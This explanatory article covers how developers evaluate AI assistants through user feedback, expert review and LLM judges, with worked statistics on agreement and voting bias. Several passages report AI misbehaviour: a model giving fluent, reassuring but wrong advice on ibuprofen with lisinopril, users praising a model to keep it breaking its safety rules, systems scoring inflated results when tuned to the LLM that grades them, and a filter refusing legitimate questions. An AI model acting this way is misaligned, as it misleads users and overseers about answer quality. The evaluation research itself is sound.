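# Human-in-the-loop evaluation of AI assistants: user feedback, expert review and automated labels

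## Users' reactions, expert judgement and automated labels

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Most assistants run on a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned to produce text by training on a great deal of it. Developers revise these models often. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of one model, GPT-4o, in about a year. With each update, developers have to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. Human-in-the-loop evaluation makes people's judgement part of that decision.

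User-sourced signals include explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a reaction the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer reads as a reaction, such as rephrasing a question, copying an answer or leaving. Developers compute it from telemetry, the product's automatic record of use. In expert review, people with relevant knowledge judge answers against written criteria or try the assistant by hand. Developers also pay crowd raters, people without special expertise, to label answers by following instructions. Increasingly, a program judges answers instead of a person, and its verdict is called an automated label. Often the program is an LLM judge, which is an LLM instructed to grade or compare answers.

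### One answer on its way to users

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for back pain while on lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. A careful answer would warn that ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect and strain the kidneys, and would suggest asking a pharmacist. A candidate model (a new version not yet released) replies that the combination is fine and adds friendly advice about stretching. Which form of evaluation would catch this mistake?

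The first chance to catch the candidate's mistake is the offline evaluation, a test on a fixed set of prompts that the developer runs before users see the model. OpenAI's sets cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude, distinguishes code-based, model-based and human graders in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Code is fast and reproducible but brittle. For example, a check for the word "pharmacist" would fail a good answer that recommends asking a doctor. An LLM judge with the criterion "warns about the interaction" can handle both wordings, but it can err, so Anthropic recommends calibrating such judges closely against human experts. With either method, a person has already made the important decision by writing the criterion. If the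 set contains no question about drug interactions, the candidate's mistake doesn't affect the score.

OpenAI has since added a step that reduces this dependence on what test writers think of. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent real conversations, removing the old model's reply and generating a new one with the candidate model. Automated checks then look for undesired behaviour in the new replies and estimate how common it will be after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, which would turn a true rate of 10 in 100,000 into an estimate of 15 or about 6.7. The method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Real users wrote the prompts, so the ibuprofen question may well turn up, but a check still has to detect that the reply is faulty.

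Before a launch, OpenAI's internal experts spend considerable time talking to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks". They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, and they also rely on taste. They might dislike a breezy tone in an answer about medication, but they are experienced model designers, not pharmacists, and can miss a fluent answer that is wrong. OpenAI also runs separate safety tests that can block a release. In 2025 these tests focused on harm by malicious users, with some testing of high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

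If the candidate looks promising, the developer runs an A/B test, giving randomly chosen users different versions and comparing what they do. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Users are now the judges, though most do not think of themselves that way. The person with the sore back has received a quick, kind, reassuring answer and has no reason to press thumbs-down. A/B tests are also slow. Anthropic says a statistically significant result takes days or weeks. It is also hard to tell from the figures why they changed.

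After release, the developer monitors the assistant through telemetry, complaints and automated labels on a sample of live conversations. There is usually no correct answer on file to compare these conversations with, so teams rely more heavily on LLM judges that work without one, as Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar explain in their practitioners' guide *AI Evals*. Monitoring finds a problem only after it has reached users, but the developer can use what it finds in the first stage of evaluation. For example, a pharmacist who reads the ibuprofen conversation in a sample can turn it into a test prompt for the next candidate.

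Few organisations run all of these stages. Husain and Shankar recommend that, at a minimum, one person who knows the subject and the users spend half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change.

### Four meanings of a good answer

The reader liked the ibuprofen reply, but it was wrong. This is common, so "quality" should be assessed as several separate things. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, agreement with the Model Spec, safety and whether users like the response separately among the things it rewards in training. Four questions matter most for evaluation.

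The only question users can settle themselves is whether they liked the answer. Ratings, surveys and side-by-side choices give direct evidence of this, at least for the users who respond. Implicit feedback is less direct, since a user may leave a conversation because they are satisfied or because they have given up.

Checking whether an answer is correct requires an expert, a set of known answers or a test that runs the code the assistant writes. Users' reactions can miss many errors. *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian et al., 2024) reports that an early version of Adobe's assistant had an error rate above 50%, yet users' surveys and feedback sessions gave no sign that they perceived so many errors. This was partly because people forgive a failure that they can fix by rephrasing the question. But the team also found wrong answers that look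 right, which users can't report because they don't notice the error. The team placed these answers in the most severe of its three error classes.

The hardest thing to observe is whether the answer helped in the end. For the user with back pain, that depends on what happens to the pain, the blood pressure and the kidneys over the following weeks, which the product doesn't record. Maharaj and colleagues note that the tasks through which users reach their goals are often very delayed. They therefore aim for correctness, on the reasonable but unproven assumption that a more correct assistant will lead to better outcomes later. Where an assistant acts as well as talks, developers can at least check the immediate result. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the database. This check doesn't show whether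 the traveller was better off taking the flight.

Judging whether an answer followed the developer's rules is a separate task, because the reviewer needs to know the rules as well as the facts. If the rules require a referral to a professional for questions about prescription drugs, a perfectly accurate answer without a referral breaks them. OpenAI now has a test suite for this, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) present in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* as a measure of how well models follow the Model Spec. According to GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, outsiders can look at two kinds of evidence, the model's behaviour and the process the developer followed.

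A test score can also conflate these meanings. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, working on a simulated flight booking, found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but the test as written scored the attempt as a failure.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Judgements of correctness and rule-following are only as reliable as the reviewers who make them. One basic check is to have two reviewers label the same answers independently and count how often they agree. But when most answers pass, the raw count can greatly overstate the reviewers' reliability.

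Take 100 answers. Two reviewers each pass 90 of them, and they agree on 84. The totals leave only one way to fill in the table:

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First reviewer fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

An agreement of 84% sounds respectable. But suppose both reviewers had passed nine answers in ten at random, without reading any. They would both pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance alone would give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the available room above chance the reviewers actually fill:

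kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The figure is so low here because, as the table shows, each reviewer failed ten answers but they had only two of those in common. They hardly agree on which answers are bad, which is what matters to the developer.

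Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the reviewers. If each reviewer had passed 50 of the 100 answers and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.68. Comparing kappas from different sets of answers is therefore risky. Husain and Shankar prefer to check an automated judge by measuring the share of real failures it catches and the share of good answers it passes. With the first reviewer's verdicts as the standard, the second reviewer caught 20% of the failures and passed 91% of the good answers, so the second reviewer's main weakness was missing failures.

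A low kappa is often a sign of vague criteria. Husain and Shankar advise reviewers to discuss each disagreement, find the part of the criteria that caused it, rewrite that part and label the affected answers again. For smaller companies, they recommend having a single expert make the final decision. This is quick and consistent, but the company loses its only measure of how disputable the labels are. A high kappa doesn't guarantee that labels are correct, since two reviewers with the same misconception about ibuprofen will agree perfectly.

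### From amplification to replacement

The same arithmetic applies when one of the two reviewers is an LLM. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, encountered this case early. They test search systems against relevance judgements, which are labels that record which documents answer which query. People have traditionally made these labels, at great expense. For 50 queries in one round of TREC, the evaluation series of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, assessors judged more than 86,000 documents, which took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000.

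That figure comes from Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, who arranged the possible divisions of labour along a range. An earlier sketch, in *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), had expressed it in percentages, from all human to all machine. The published version has four positions:

| Position | Who does what |
|---|---|
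| People alone | People make every judgement; software at most highlights words or groups similar documents |
| People with AI help | People judge with the aid of, for example, summaries that an LLM has written |
| AI labels that people check | An LLM produces a label and a reason, and a person accepts or rejects it |
| AI labels alone | An LLM makes every judgement |

Uses of automation range from amplifying human judgement to replacing it. In amplification, automation makes human judgement reach further or become more accurate, and people still set the standard. In replacement, automated labels or user data serve as the verdict, and no human judgement checks them. Even a million automated labels can amplify expert judgement if experts check a random sample and the developer corrects for the errors they find. A developer who decides on a release from thumbs-up rates alone is practising replacement,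 even with no LLM judge involved. A process in which people review an LLM's labels can also become replacement unnoticed, because people who see the LLM's label first tend to go along with it, even when it is wrong.

When Faggioli and colleagues considered full automation in a 2023 paper, most of them did not think it was the best path to credible research, even though a GPT-3.5 label cost about one cent and a human judgement in a comparable study cost 25 cents. Their own trial supported this caution. On 10,828 passages, GPT-3.5's relevant-or-not labels matched the official ones about 70% of the time, where chance would have given 59%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.26, compared with the 0.52 they cite for a similar comparison between two sets of human judgements.

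GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and a larger trial with a newer model had a different result. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) tested all four arrangements at TREC 2024, on 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. They compared how GPT-4o's labels and human labels ranked the systems, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of systems alike and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. Tau was 0.89 when the systems were ranked by a standard score for their top 20 results. Letting people edit the LLM's labels, or judge only what the LLM had not discarded, brought the rankings no closer to the fully manual one. The researchers concluded that human involvement had no obvious benefit to justify its cost.

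The conclusion holds for ranking systems, and more weakly for other uses. The average tau for individual queries was only 0.55, and the close match appeared after averaging over 27 queries. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know which of two versions is better overall, but not for one who wants to know whether a particular answer about ibuprofen is safe. The arrangements with human help also used different queries from the fully manual one, and no two people judged the same query, so there is no measure of agreement between people to compare with the LLM's results.

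The human labels were also sometimes wrong. For a query about high cancer rates on "the east coast", an assessor gave the top relevance score to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. GPT-4o labelled the passage "not relevant", and Upadhyay and colleagues agreed. Evaluators check other labels against human reference labels, so when a reference label is wrong, a better machine label counts as an error.

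Replacing human labels with an LLM's has a further weakness, which appears only when developers build their systems with the same LLM that grades them. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, took the 60 best systems from the same TREC data and re-sorted each system's results by the LLM's labels. The results improved according to human labels. But when the LLM's labels also determined the scores, human and automatic evaluation disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, up from about 8%. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with the LLM's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. A developer who trains an assistant on an LLM judge's verdicts and then tests it with the same judge risks inflating its scores in the same way.

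*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a middle course in which the LLM decides the cases where it is highly confident and people decide the rest. How much human judgement this preserves depends on whether the model is less confident when it is wrong.

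## How user feedback is recorded, and whose reactions are missing

Experts and LLM judges label whatever answers the developer gives them, but users choose whether to react. The user with back pain might read the wrong reply about ibuprofen, type "thanks" and close the app. The log contains a short conversation, a polite last message and no vote. The developer has to work out what that record means, and what the many users who gave no opinion would have said.

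### The signals and their possible meanings

Most products log at least some of these signals:

| Signal | What the product logs | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A click on a button under one answer | The answer was good or bad, or the user liked its tone or disliked a true answer |
| Emoji reaction | The emoji and the message it belongs to | Approval, affection, politeness or a joke |
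| Survey answer | A score and perhaps a comment | A verdict on the last answer, the whole product or its price |
| Rephrasing | A message that resembles the user's previous one | The answer failed, or the user wants a variation on a good one |
| Complaint | A message with words such as "wrong" | The assistant made a mistake, or the user did |
| Copying | A click on "copy", or selected text | The answer was useful, or the user means to check it or repair it by hand |
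| Reading time | The time before the user scrolls on or writes again | Interest, confusion or a phone left on the table |
| Abandonment | No activity for a set period | The user gave up, got what they needed or had to catch a train |
| Return visit | A later session from the same account | The assistant is useful, or the problem is still there |

Thumbs are the easiest of these to interpret, but few people press them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users do. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 explicit dislikes and 10,337 repeated questions in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant. At Meta, about 0.1% of messages receive a love reaction. A survey can reach people who never press a button, but it interrupts them, and Chang and colleagues cite research suggesting that frequent requests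 for feedback make users less satisfied.

Users express more in their next message, but it needs interpreting. *UXBench* finds repeated and rephrased questions by comparing the wording of consecutive messages, and finds complaints by searching for set phrases. An LLM then checks the matches. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a more cautious system, in which an LLM first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. The system treats sarcasm, hedging, reluctant acceptance and thanks for the effort as unclear, and scores only clear verdicts.

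Users who rephrase a request aren't always dissatisfied with the response. In a conversation from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a user asks for 20 more themes for a children's summer camp, receives them and writes "give me 20 more". The researchers classify this as another attempt at the same request, but the user may have liked the list and wanted a longer one. This ambiguity can also distort comparisons between products. In Adobe Express, a design tool, the rephrasing rate is 44.4% in the chat assistant and 33.1% in template search, which makes the assistant look worse. Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku (2026), in *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently*, explain that people who search again usually didn't find what they wanted, while people in the chat mostly want to adjust a design they can already see ("make it bluer").

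Even copying an answer is an imperfect sign of success, although people don't usually copy something useless. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of AI assistants, some of whom described copying answers without checking them when they were short of time. Others accepted an answer they knew to be poor and fixed it by hand, because that was quicker than asking again. Sharing an answer is just as ambiguous, as Hong and colleagues note, because users share answers to complain about them as well as to recommend them. The rate of "meaningful action" in Adobe Express chat ranged from 7.6% to 40.5%, depending on which actions the definition included.

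The evidence on reading time is mixed even for ordinary web pages. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) cites one study in which reading time indicated interest in news stories, and another in which it varied too much between people and tasks to indicate whether a document was relevant. *UXBench* uses reading time only to detect skimming, flagging users who write again within 30 seconds and have spent less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer. This rule can't distinguish a user who has lost patience from one who found the answer in the first line and moved on to the next question.

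### Leaving, returning and the precedent of search engines

Search engine developers learned long ago to interpret both clicks and missing clicks with care. Joachims and colleagues tracked students' eye movements during Google searches and secretly swapped the top two results for some students. Students looked at both results about equally often but clicked the first far more. Even on swapped pages where judges found the second result more relevant, students clicked only the first in 10 cases and only the second in 7. Clicks were more reliable as comparisons between results. When a student skipped one result and clicked another below it, judges also preferred the clicked result about 81% of the time, not far below the 90% agreement between two judges. An assistant usually gives one answer, so there is no skipped alternative to compare it with.

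A search without a click can also be a success. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, sampled Google searches after which the user neither clicked a result nor searched again for 24 hours. They judged whether a results page alone could have answered each query, as it can for a weather forecast or an exchange rate. The share of such queries ranged from 19% on PCs in Japan to 55% on mobile phones in the United States. These are upper limits, because the researchers imagined an ideal results page and could not ask the users. *Leaving So Soon?*, a Microsoft study, collected users' reasons for not clicking. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one case in five had nothing to do with either satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

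*TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding an assistant's failures, treats an abrupt end to a session as a high-confidence sign of dissatisfaction, in the same class as a thumbs-down. But assistants are meant to answer on the spot, so many users probably leave because they got what they needed. A session can also appear to end when the user hasn't left. Adobe Express recorded an abandonment rate of 59.5% for chat, but its log assigns the export of a finished design from the chat to a new session, so some of the most successful users are counted as having given up.

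Return visits cover a longer period, which helps when a user needs time to find out whether an answer worked. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that success is better measured by whether users leave having done what they came for than by how much time they spend, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. But a return reveals little about any particular answer. For example, the user who took ibuprofen might come back a week later to ask about swollen ankles.

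### Feedback inside conversations

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the user messages in 109 conversations from two public collections to find out how often users react in words. WildChat contains everyday conversations with GPT models, which people could use for free if they shared their logs. LMSYS comes from a site where people test and compare models. A message counted as feedback if it praised the answer, rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something missing, such as labels on a chart.

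Feedback was very common, especially late in a conversation. In WildChat it appeared in 30 of 34 second messages and in 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Most feedback was negative, and praise was rare. But all these conversations had at least two user messages, so people who left after the first answer are missing. The LMSYS conversations also came from a set in which earlier researchers had already marked feedback. The rate among all users is surely much lower. Sharma and colleagues cite an automated search of about a million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in fewer than 4%.

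However, automated searches for feedback miss a lot of it. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in their hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise was also a poor sign that the model had behaved well. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage it to continue.

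The researchers then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They took requests whose answers had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the request alone or with the complaint in view. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set of answers. These are the results with WildChat data:

| New answers written from | Vicuna, short questions (MT-Bench) | Vicuna, long questions (WildBench) | Mistral, short questions (MT-Bench) | Mistral, long questions (WildBench) |
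|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 6.4 | 28.0 | 5.8 | 51.7 |
| The request and the complaint | 6.9 | 23.4 | 6.3 | 31.8 |

With LMSYS data, using the complaints helped Vicuna slightly on the short questions but did not help Mistral. Both models again did worse on the long questions.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. Training on past failures may help only with easier tasks. Or the long questions may already state exactly what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unstated preferences follows them less closely. The way they built the training data makes the second explanation plausible. If a user asks for a summary and then says it should be shorter, the model is trained to give the short version in response to the first request, even though that request didn't call for brevity. In the LMSYS data, a reward model (a program that scores answers)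 given only the original request scored the answer written without the complaint higher 81% of the time. When the reward model was also given the complaint, each answer scored higher about half the time.

### Mouse and eye movements

Some signals require no deliberate reaction. Chang and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to question LLMs about topics they had probably heard of but didn't know well. For each topic, a worker asked at least three questions, spent at least 90 seconds on the page and recorded which answers they preferred. The website logged the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking, both about ten times a second. The dataset contains 1,336 tasks from 59 workers, after the researchers removed 24 other workers for poor work.

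In 695 side-by-side comparisons, programs given only the text predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Adding mouse and eye data raised this to 64%. Mouse data alone gave 63%, and eye data alone gave 61%. Workers tended to spend longer on answers they liked and to read more of them. They had to scroll through long answers, so their mouse movements on those answers followed where they were looking.

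The 64% is probably a little too high. The researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. Some measurements also covered the time when workers were entering their preferences, so the mouse data may partly reflect the vote. The workers were also paid to read, and someone glancing at a phone may leave much weaker traces.

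### How voluntary votes distort approval

The people who react are not a random sample of users. Four of the five inexperienced users whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed had not known that they could give feedback. *UXBench* covers only people who opted in to sharing their conversations. Users may also be more likely to vote when something has annoyed them.

Suppose that a share p of answers satisfies the user. Satisfied users vote at rate a and always press thumbs-up. Dissatisfied users vote at rate b and always press thumbs-down. Out of N answers, the developer receives Npa thumbs-up and N(1 − p)b thumbs-down. N cancels, which leaves:

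observed approval = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If 80% of 100,000 answers satisfy users, and satisfied users give a thumbs-up 0.5% of the time (a) while dissatisfied users give a thumbs-down 2% of the time (b), the product records 400 of each. Observed approval is then 50%, although actual satisfaction is 80%. A product with ten times as many users would get the same wrong figure with a smaller margin of error.

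Now suppose the developer makes the thumbs-up button more prominent and a doubles to 1%. Thumbs-up double to 800 while thumbs-down stay at 400, so approval rises from 50% to 67% with no change in quality. Even if the answers had become worse and p had fallen to 70%, approval would still have risen to 54%.

The distortion depends only on the ratio of a to b, because the observed odds of approval are the true odds multiplied by a/b, here 4 × ¼ = 1. If the two rates are equal, observed approval matches true satisfaction however few people vote. If they differ but stay constant, observed approval still rises with satisfaction, but by the wrong amount. A rise in satisfaction from 80% to 84% would appear as a rise in approval from 50% to 57%.

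### Asking a random sample, or reweighting the votes

The most direct remedy is to choose answers at random and ask the users who received them whether they were satisfied. Not all of them will reply, so the formula still applies, with the survey's response rates as a and b. If 20% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users reply, a true satisfaction rate of 80% appears as 73%. The result is exactly right only if both groups are equally likely to reply. Without assuming this, a developer can still calculate a range for the true rate. If 600 of 1,000 users reply and 480 of them are satisfied, the share among all 1,000 lies between 48% and 88%, depending on how many of the other 400 were satisfied. The sample also has to include people who left after one answer, so the survey can't wait until the next time someone opens the app.

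Reweighting uses the votes the developer already has. If the developer knows the voting rates a and b, it can divide each count by its rate: 400 / 0.005 = 80,000 satisfied users and 400 / 0.02 = 20,000 dissatisfied users, which recovers the true 80%. But the developer can't work out the rates from the votes alone. The same 400 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down would result if 50% of answers satisfied users and everyone voted at 0.8%, or if only 20% did and the two rates were reversed. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) describe this as two equations with three unknowns in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*.

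One way around the problem is to reweight votes by topic, so that a topic with half of the conversations but a tenth of the votes counts for half of the result. This assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to vote. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated what happens when they aren't. They used about 10,000 LLM answers and treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, which made 62% of the answers good. They then made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to vote as satisfied ones. Raw approval was 26%, and reweighting by topic raised it only to 36–38%.

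They did better by assuming that about 7% of satisfied users vote and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. The estimate rose to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. However, 7% was also the average rate they had built into the simulation, and a real developer wouldn't have that advantage. When they made both groups equally likely to vote, the correction increased the error from 2.5 percentage points to 12.5.

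For real products, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating b/a from the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up, assuming that about half of all answers satisfy users. In the worked example that ratio is 1, although b/a is really 4, so the corrected estimate is 50% again. Taken literally, the method gives 50% whatever the votes are, because the assumption cancels them out. They argue that the method isn't circular, since their model treats the ratio only as the centre of a wide range. This reduces the problem, but the estimate still leans towards the initial guess of 50%.

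The missing number has to come from outside the votes, for example from a random survey or from a small set of conversations that people have judged, which Morandi and Viswanathan recommend as a check. If a survey puts satisfaction at 80%, the developer can calculate from the vote counts that a is 0.5% and b is 2%, and can use these figures to correct later votes as long as the rates stay the same. After the change to the thumbs-up button, the old rates would give an impossible 160,000 satisfied users out of 100,000.

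## How experts review an assistant's answers

A developer who wants to correct for skewed votes needs a set of answers that competent people have judged. The developer has to decide which answers reviewers should read, what they should look for and what to do when they disagree.

### The steps of a review

The result of an expert review depends heavily on how the sample is drawn, which is the first step. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The same product scored 59 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test set that OpenAI released alongside it. About a third of that set comes from doctors who were trying to make the model fail, and OpenAI overrepresented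 the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The scoring also differs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A random sample shows how often users receive a bad answer, while hard cases expose more weaknesses per hour of reading. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar recommend including some random conversations in every batch, because a targeted search tends to find failures that the team already knows about.

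Experts then decide what counts as a failure. Reviewers who start with a list of criteria can overlook problems that aren't on it. Husain and Shankar advise an expert to start by reading at least 30 conversations and writing free notes on anything that makes the product less useful. The expert then groups similar notes into types of failure and keeps reading until new conversations reveal no new types, usually after 100 or more in total.

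A useful criterion is narrow enough to judge with a yes or no, such as "warns that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril" rather than "gives safe advice about ibuprofen", which is too vague. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), clinicians limited each criterion to one expected or prohibited behaviour, and merged or split criteria that would have scored the same medical claim twice. Criteria can also cover what an answer leaves out. For a case of back pain in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), the assistant had to ask about fever, chills and intravenous drug use, which can point to an infection of the spine.

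Husain and Shankar prefer pass-or-fail judgments to a scale from 1 to 5, because reviewers disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose the middle when unsure. A developer who wants finer detail can split a criterion into several checks, such as one for each of five facts the answer should include.

Reviewers next practise on shared examples, which also reveals criteria they interpret differently. They then label the real sample independently. The grading platform in *TripleGrader* (2026) hides other people's scores during this first round and sends items with widely differing scores to discussion. Developers should calculate agreement from the first round, because reviewers' judgments are no longer independent after discussion.

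When discussion doesn't settle a case, someone has to decide it. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), one physician wrote each conversation and its criteria, another reviewed them, and a final stage resolved any remaining ambiguity. Keeping the original labels next to the final one is useful because later users of the data can see which verdicts were disputed.

### Sorting errors by type at Adobe

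The last step is to sort the errors so that the team knows what to fix first. In 2024, Maharaj and colleagues described how Adobe did this for its enterprise assistant. The product was still under development, and the error rates they give are illustrative.

The evaluation began with customers' feedback, which proved too sparse. Customers gave no explicit feedback on 76% of interactions. Two of the ten client organisations gave none at all, and one user supplied about 30% of the feedback. A thumbs-down also couldn't show which part of the assistant had failed, for example whether it had misunderstood the question or retrieved the wrong document. Public benchmarks couldn't fill the gap because they rarely cover a specialised product. A new benchmark takes expert labour to write and goes out of date as customers' questions change.

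The team therefore had people label real conversations, and sorted the errors by how users experience them:

| Severity | What the user sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The answer looks right but is wrong | A convincing invention, or a wrong figure that is hard to check |
| 1 | The answer looks wrong and the user is stuck | A generic error message |
| 2 | The answer looks wrong but the user can recover | A misunderstanding that rephrasing fixes |

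Ranking errors by severity helped the team choose what to fix. Many Severity 0 errors occurred when the assistant answered questions outside its scope, so the team added a filter to reject such questions. About 90% of the filter's rejections were correct, but the rest blocked legitimate questions. The team couldn't quickly improve the filter, so they let users override a refusal, which reduced the error from Severity 1 to Severity 2. A plain error rate would have shown no improvement because the filter still made the same mistakes.

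However, the scale doesn't measure harm. The ibuprofen reply and a wrong explanation of a menu option would both be rated Severity 0. Reviewers of a medical assistant would need a second scale for the harm to someone who follows the advice.

Because experts' time is expensive, Maharaj and colleagues gave the large-scale labelling to trained non-experts, while engineers who knew how the assistant worked analysed a sample of the errors. Non-experts are the reviewers most likely to miss Severity 0 errors, because these errors look right.

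### Rubrics, blind comparisons and hands-on testing

Experts can judge answers against a rubric (a written set of criteria), compare answers without knowing who wrote them, or try the assistant themselves.

A rubric makes every reviewer look for the same things, so it is best at catching omissions and known errors, but it misses anything its writers couldn't put into words. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 clinicians helped write and check criteria for Hyperscribe, a program that drafts notes of patients' visits. Each compared three to five drafts and picked the best and worst before writing criteria. They still found it hard to write criteria for a patient's emotions and for a recurring mistake in which Hyperscribe recorded a clinician's personal anecdote as part of the patient's history.

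In a blind comparison, reviewers can consider qualities that are not on a checklist. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, supplied by experts with an average of 14 years of experience. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by AI models and people. They weighed style, structure and relevance as well as correctness. The writing could still reveal which model had produced it, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

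A comparison shows which answer is better but not whether either is acceptable, and a win rate counts a loss over poor formatting the same as a loss over dangerous advice. Patwardhan and colleagues asked another group of experts to rate GPT-5's work where it had lost to a person's. The experts most often judged it usable but weaker. They rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm.

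Hands-on testing finds failures that nobody predicted and failures that arise only in conversation. A pharmacist might ask about ibuprofen, mention lisinopril two messages later and see whether the assistant corrects its earlier advice. Testers decide what to try as they go, so their results can't show how common a failure is. But what they find can become a fixed test, as it did in HealthBench Professional.

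### How far experts agree

OpenAI built the original HealthBench (2025), a test of answers to health questions, with 262 physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of these physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of judgements were "met", chance would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.36.

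Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their labels, so a few strict or lenient reviewers don't explain the disagreement. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where medicine had no settled answer, the rate was 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty. Developers can therefore reduce some disagreement by giving reviewers fuller cases, but the gain may be modest because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

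In GDPval, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time and with an automated grader 66% of the time. When one reviewer called a tie and the other picked a winner, Patwardhan and colleagues counted it as half an agreement. Two reviewers who picked winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so the experts were less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Experts agreed weakly on business advice too. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business professionals wrote 413 tasks from cases they had worked on in Europe. Two of these experts graded each answer from six models. They scored five general qualities from 1 to 5, checked 5 to 10 points specific to the task, and ranked the answers. Kendall's tau between two experts' orderings was 0.34 for the rankings, 0.35 for the general scores and 0.43 for the checklists. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.34 means that two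 experts ordered about two-thirds of the pairs of answers the same way.

An LLM judge agreed with individual experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other, with taus of 0.47 to 0.51. It also exaggerated the differences between models, scoring the best model 4.54 out of 5 and the worst 2.72, while experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04. Tau depends only on the order of the answers, so wider gaps alone can't explain the judge's higher tau, although Arnal and colleagues dismiss it as a product of this exaggeration. A more likely explanation is that the judge's orderings contain less random variation than one person's.

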